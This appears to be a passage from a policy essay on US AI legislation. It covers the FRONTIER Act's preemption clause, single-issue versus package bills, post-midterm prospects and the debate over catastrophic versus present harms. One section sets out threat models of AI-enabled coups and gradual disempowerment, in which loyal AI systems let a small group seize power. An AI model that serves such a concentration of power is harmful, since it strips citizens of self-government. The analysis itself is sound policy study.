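The last two rows apply the test to laws that Bullock does not discuss. An employer can have a person check a dismissal, and a police department can delete plate records after three weeks, without anyone changing a model. Virginia's accuracy standard for face recognition is a closer case, because a company can meet it only by building better software. But the rule limits what Virginia's own police may use, so it would probably survive too.

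Most state laws on surveillance and work therefore look safe under either reading. The draft would do more to restrict laws that states have not written yet. For three years, for example, it would prevent a state from forbidding companies to train models to infer workers' emotions, although the state could still ban employers from using those models.

### Why the sponsors split the draft

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that states had already done far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection.

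A hypothetical vote count shows how a package can help or fail. Suppose 40 of the 100 senators support safety rules, 25 others support layoff notices, and neither group objects to the other's provision. The remaining 35 oppose new AI rules. Neither provision can get the 60 votes it needs alone, but a bill containing both gets 65. If the sponsors then add preemption, which wins over 10 opponents but loses 20 supporters, the total falls to 55.

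On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, without the job provisions. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam says the country needs a bill that "can actually pass this Congress".

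The new bill also narrows the clause on state laws. States could not add duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports, but could still regulate how people use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Bullock recommends a similar trade, in which Congress overrides state law only on the subjects it regulates itself. The narrower clause removes most of the threat to state laws on work and privacy.

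Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objects that preemption would start at once and never expire, while the new market for auditors would take years to develop. Its president, Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First, the network that received Anthropic's money.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the commerce secretary a new power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. However, the bill keeps the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged, including the exception for lawful federal activity. It would therefore do nothing about an agency that lawfully used a frontier model to search Americans' records.

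LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and lists no later action as of September. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### Single-issue bills

Separate bills let legislators find different allies for each problem. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, worked with a Democrat on reporting AI job losses, investigated Flock's cameras, and in September demanded answers from OpenAI about a test that led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Democrats can work with him on one of these subjects without accepting his views on the others.

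Separate bills can also pass, though rarely. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker June 2026* (2026), a selective list, contained one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. Its victims were easy to identify, and it faced almost no organised opposition. Bills to require warrants for Section 702 searches or to tax AI companies have powerful opponents, so they are unlikely to pass as easily.

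A narrow bill on catastrophic risk can also fail. In September, the Senate negotiated one that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators were Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Shortly afterwards, a Republican objection blocked a safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

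States have had more success with separate laws. California enacted SB 53 in 2025 and its laws on automated dismissals, emotion recognition and layoff notices a year later. Each bill had its own sponsors, opponents and amendments, so the bargaining over SB 947 did not put SB 53 at risk. But California workers got nothing in return when legislators weakened SB 947, because there was no larger package to bargain over.

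### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive the president's veto, and the administration prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for a modest law on core concerns.

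The president's veto favours bills that both parties already support. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both, and OpenAI was lobbying in September for compulsory national safety rules. The president would be much less likely to sign a large package that included Casar's tax or a warrant rule for the FBI. Democrats could attach such measures to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill, but they would still need his signature.

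Congressional oversight does not need the president's signature. House Democrats are preparing a select committee on AI that could demand documents and testimony, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is reportedly open to it, LaCasse writes. The committee could examine surveillance, jobs and catastrophic risk together without putting them in one bill. Democrats on the committees that already cover parts of AI may resist giving up their role. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted before the election that control of committees would let Democrats look into the Department of Homeland Security's use of face recognition.

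### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The disagreement over packages is partly about priorities. In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that fear of extinction draws attention away from biased software and surveillance, and helps companies shape regulation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had made a similar argument that March about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted legislators to deal with exploited workers and concentrated power instead of imagined digital minds.

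Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for such distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that people can hold both worries at once, but the experiments did not test the effect of years of news coverage or measure how legislators spend their time.

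In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald compared policy, web searches, social media followings and donations before and after extinction from AI became a popular subject. He found no sign that groups working on present harms had lost out, though he could not rule out that they would have gained more if nobody had discussed extinction. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on both catastrophic risk and AI at work, which is consistent with his view.

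Others have the opposite worry, that attention to present harms will crowd out efforts to prevent rare disasters. Congress can hear from people who have lost a job or been wrongfully arrested, but not from the victims of a future attack. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. This suggests that politicians will underinvest in preventing catastrophes even when prevention would save money. It is weaker evidence that laws on present harms cause the neglect, since voters ignored preparation anyway.

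A third view is that the two causes can form one coalition. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that groups can support the same policy for different reasons, without first settling which risk matters more. The 99–1 vote against the state-law ban shows how effective this can be. According to the Center for American Progress, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against the ban because it might let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Groups worried about catastrophe opposed it to protect state safety laws. But the coalition only had to remove one provision from a bill, which is easier than agreeing on the contents of a new law.

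Polls suggest that the public would support action on several fronts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80%, including majorities in both parties, wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if they slowed development. Because the Gallup question combined safety with data security, the result doesn't show which one people had in mind. Polls are also better at measuring worry than at measuring how people will vote. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI was one of the top issues for his voters, but Smith notes that it was rarely a headline issue in the campaign.

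### How surveillance and job loss could become a catastrophe

Some researchers think the division between everyday harms and catastrophic risk is wrong, because surveillance and job loss could together produce a catastrophe. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Governments respect people's interests partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate.
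2. AI could do enough of this work that rulers no longer need most people.
3. AI-enabled surveillance could also let rulers find and stop opponents before a protest grows.
4. Elections and courts would not protect people for long once they had lost both kinds of leverage.

If all four are true, a small group could take power and keep it indefinitely.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on the first two premises in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI to oil, which can give a government so much income that it has little reason to invest in its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that nobody has to plan this outcome. Companies and governments could replace people one task at a time for ordinary reasons, until the economy and the state no longer depended on human choices. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas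 Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a deliberate seizure of power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, but a leader with loyal AI systems would need far fewer.

History gives the first premise some support. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones, partly because nonviolent campaigns were better at persuading soldiers and officials to change sides. A machine that follows orders cannot be persuaded to change sides. The study finding that face recognition reduces protests in China supports the third premise, though it covers a government that was already authoritarian.

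The comparison with oil is more contested. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took most of the oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money.

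Sanders's fund would reduce the harm from job loss by giving the government half of the large AI companies, but it would also give the government income that does not depend on workers. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, so this kind of income does not inevitably undermine democracy. But Norway had strong courts and a free press before it found oil, which suggests that Congress should put the limits on surveillance in place before the government becomes rich from AI.

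The best objection to the second premise is that there is little sign of it so far. Employers have hired fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI but have kept their experienced staff, and governments still rely on millions of human officials and soldiers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt their institutions. They also warn that some measures against catastrophe, such as restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, would themselves concentrate power.

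The fourth premise may be the weakest. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the best-protected groups in most democracies because they vote. AI could also help journalists, courts and opposition parties to watch officials. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live in societies where other people still staff the army and pay most of the taxes, and that no past case shows what happens when no one has that leverage. The conclusion deserves attention even if it is unlikely, because a loss of self-government would be very hard to undo.

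Even if the argument is right, present catastrophic-risk law covers only single incidents, so it does not address a gradual loss of power through lawful decisions. Warrant rules, a ban on military mass surveillance and wider ownership of AI companies address that loss more directly. This is a reason to treat those measures as important for preventing catastrophe, but they can work without the safety tests, so it is not a reason to put them in the same bill.

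### Whether existing law is enough

Another group doubts that most new AI laws are necessary, whether in one package or many. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, made the classic version of this argument in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Horses cause many legal disputes, over sales, kicks and veterinary care, but lawyers understand these disputes better through general contract and injury law than through a special law of horses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023). He would rely first on the courts and existing agencies, and add rules only for what they could not cover. In April 2023, four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said their existing powers already applied to automated systems.

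The cases so far partly support this. A Kentucky judge applied the ordinary constitutional rule on arrests to let a man sue over a false face recognition match, federal regulators used consumer law against Rite Aid, and Chinese courts used a general labour law to award compensation to workers whom AI had replaced. In each case, the law already prohibited the harm, and the judge or regulator only had to decide that it still applied when software was involved.

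Existing law is much less useful against conduct it permits. The Defense Intelligence Agency buys phone location data because it believes the law allows it to, and an American company can generally lay off its translators because a model is cheaper. Courts cannot stop either practice by applying current rules more carefully.
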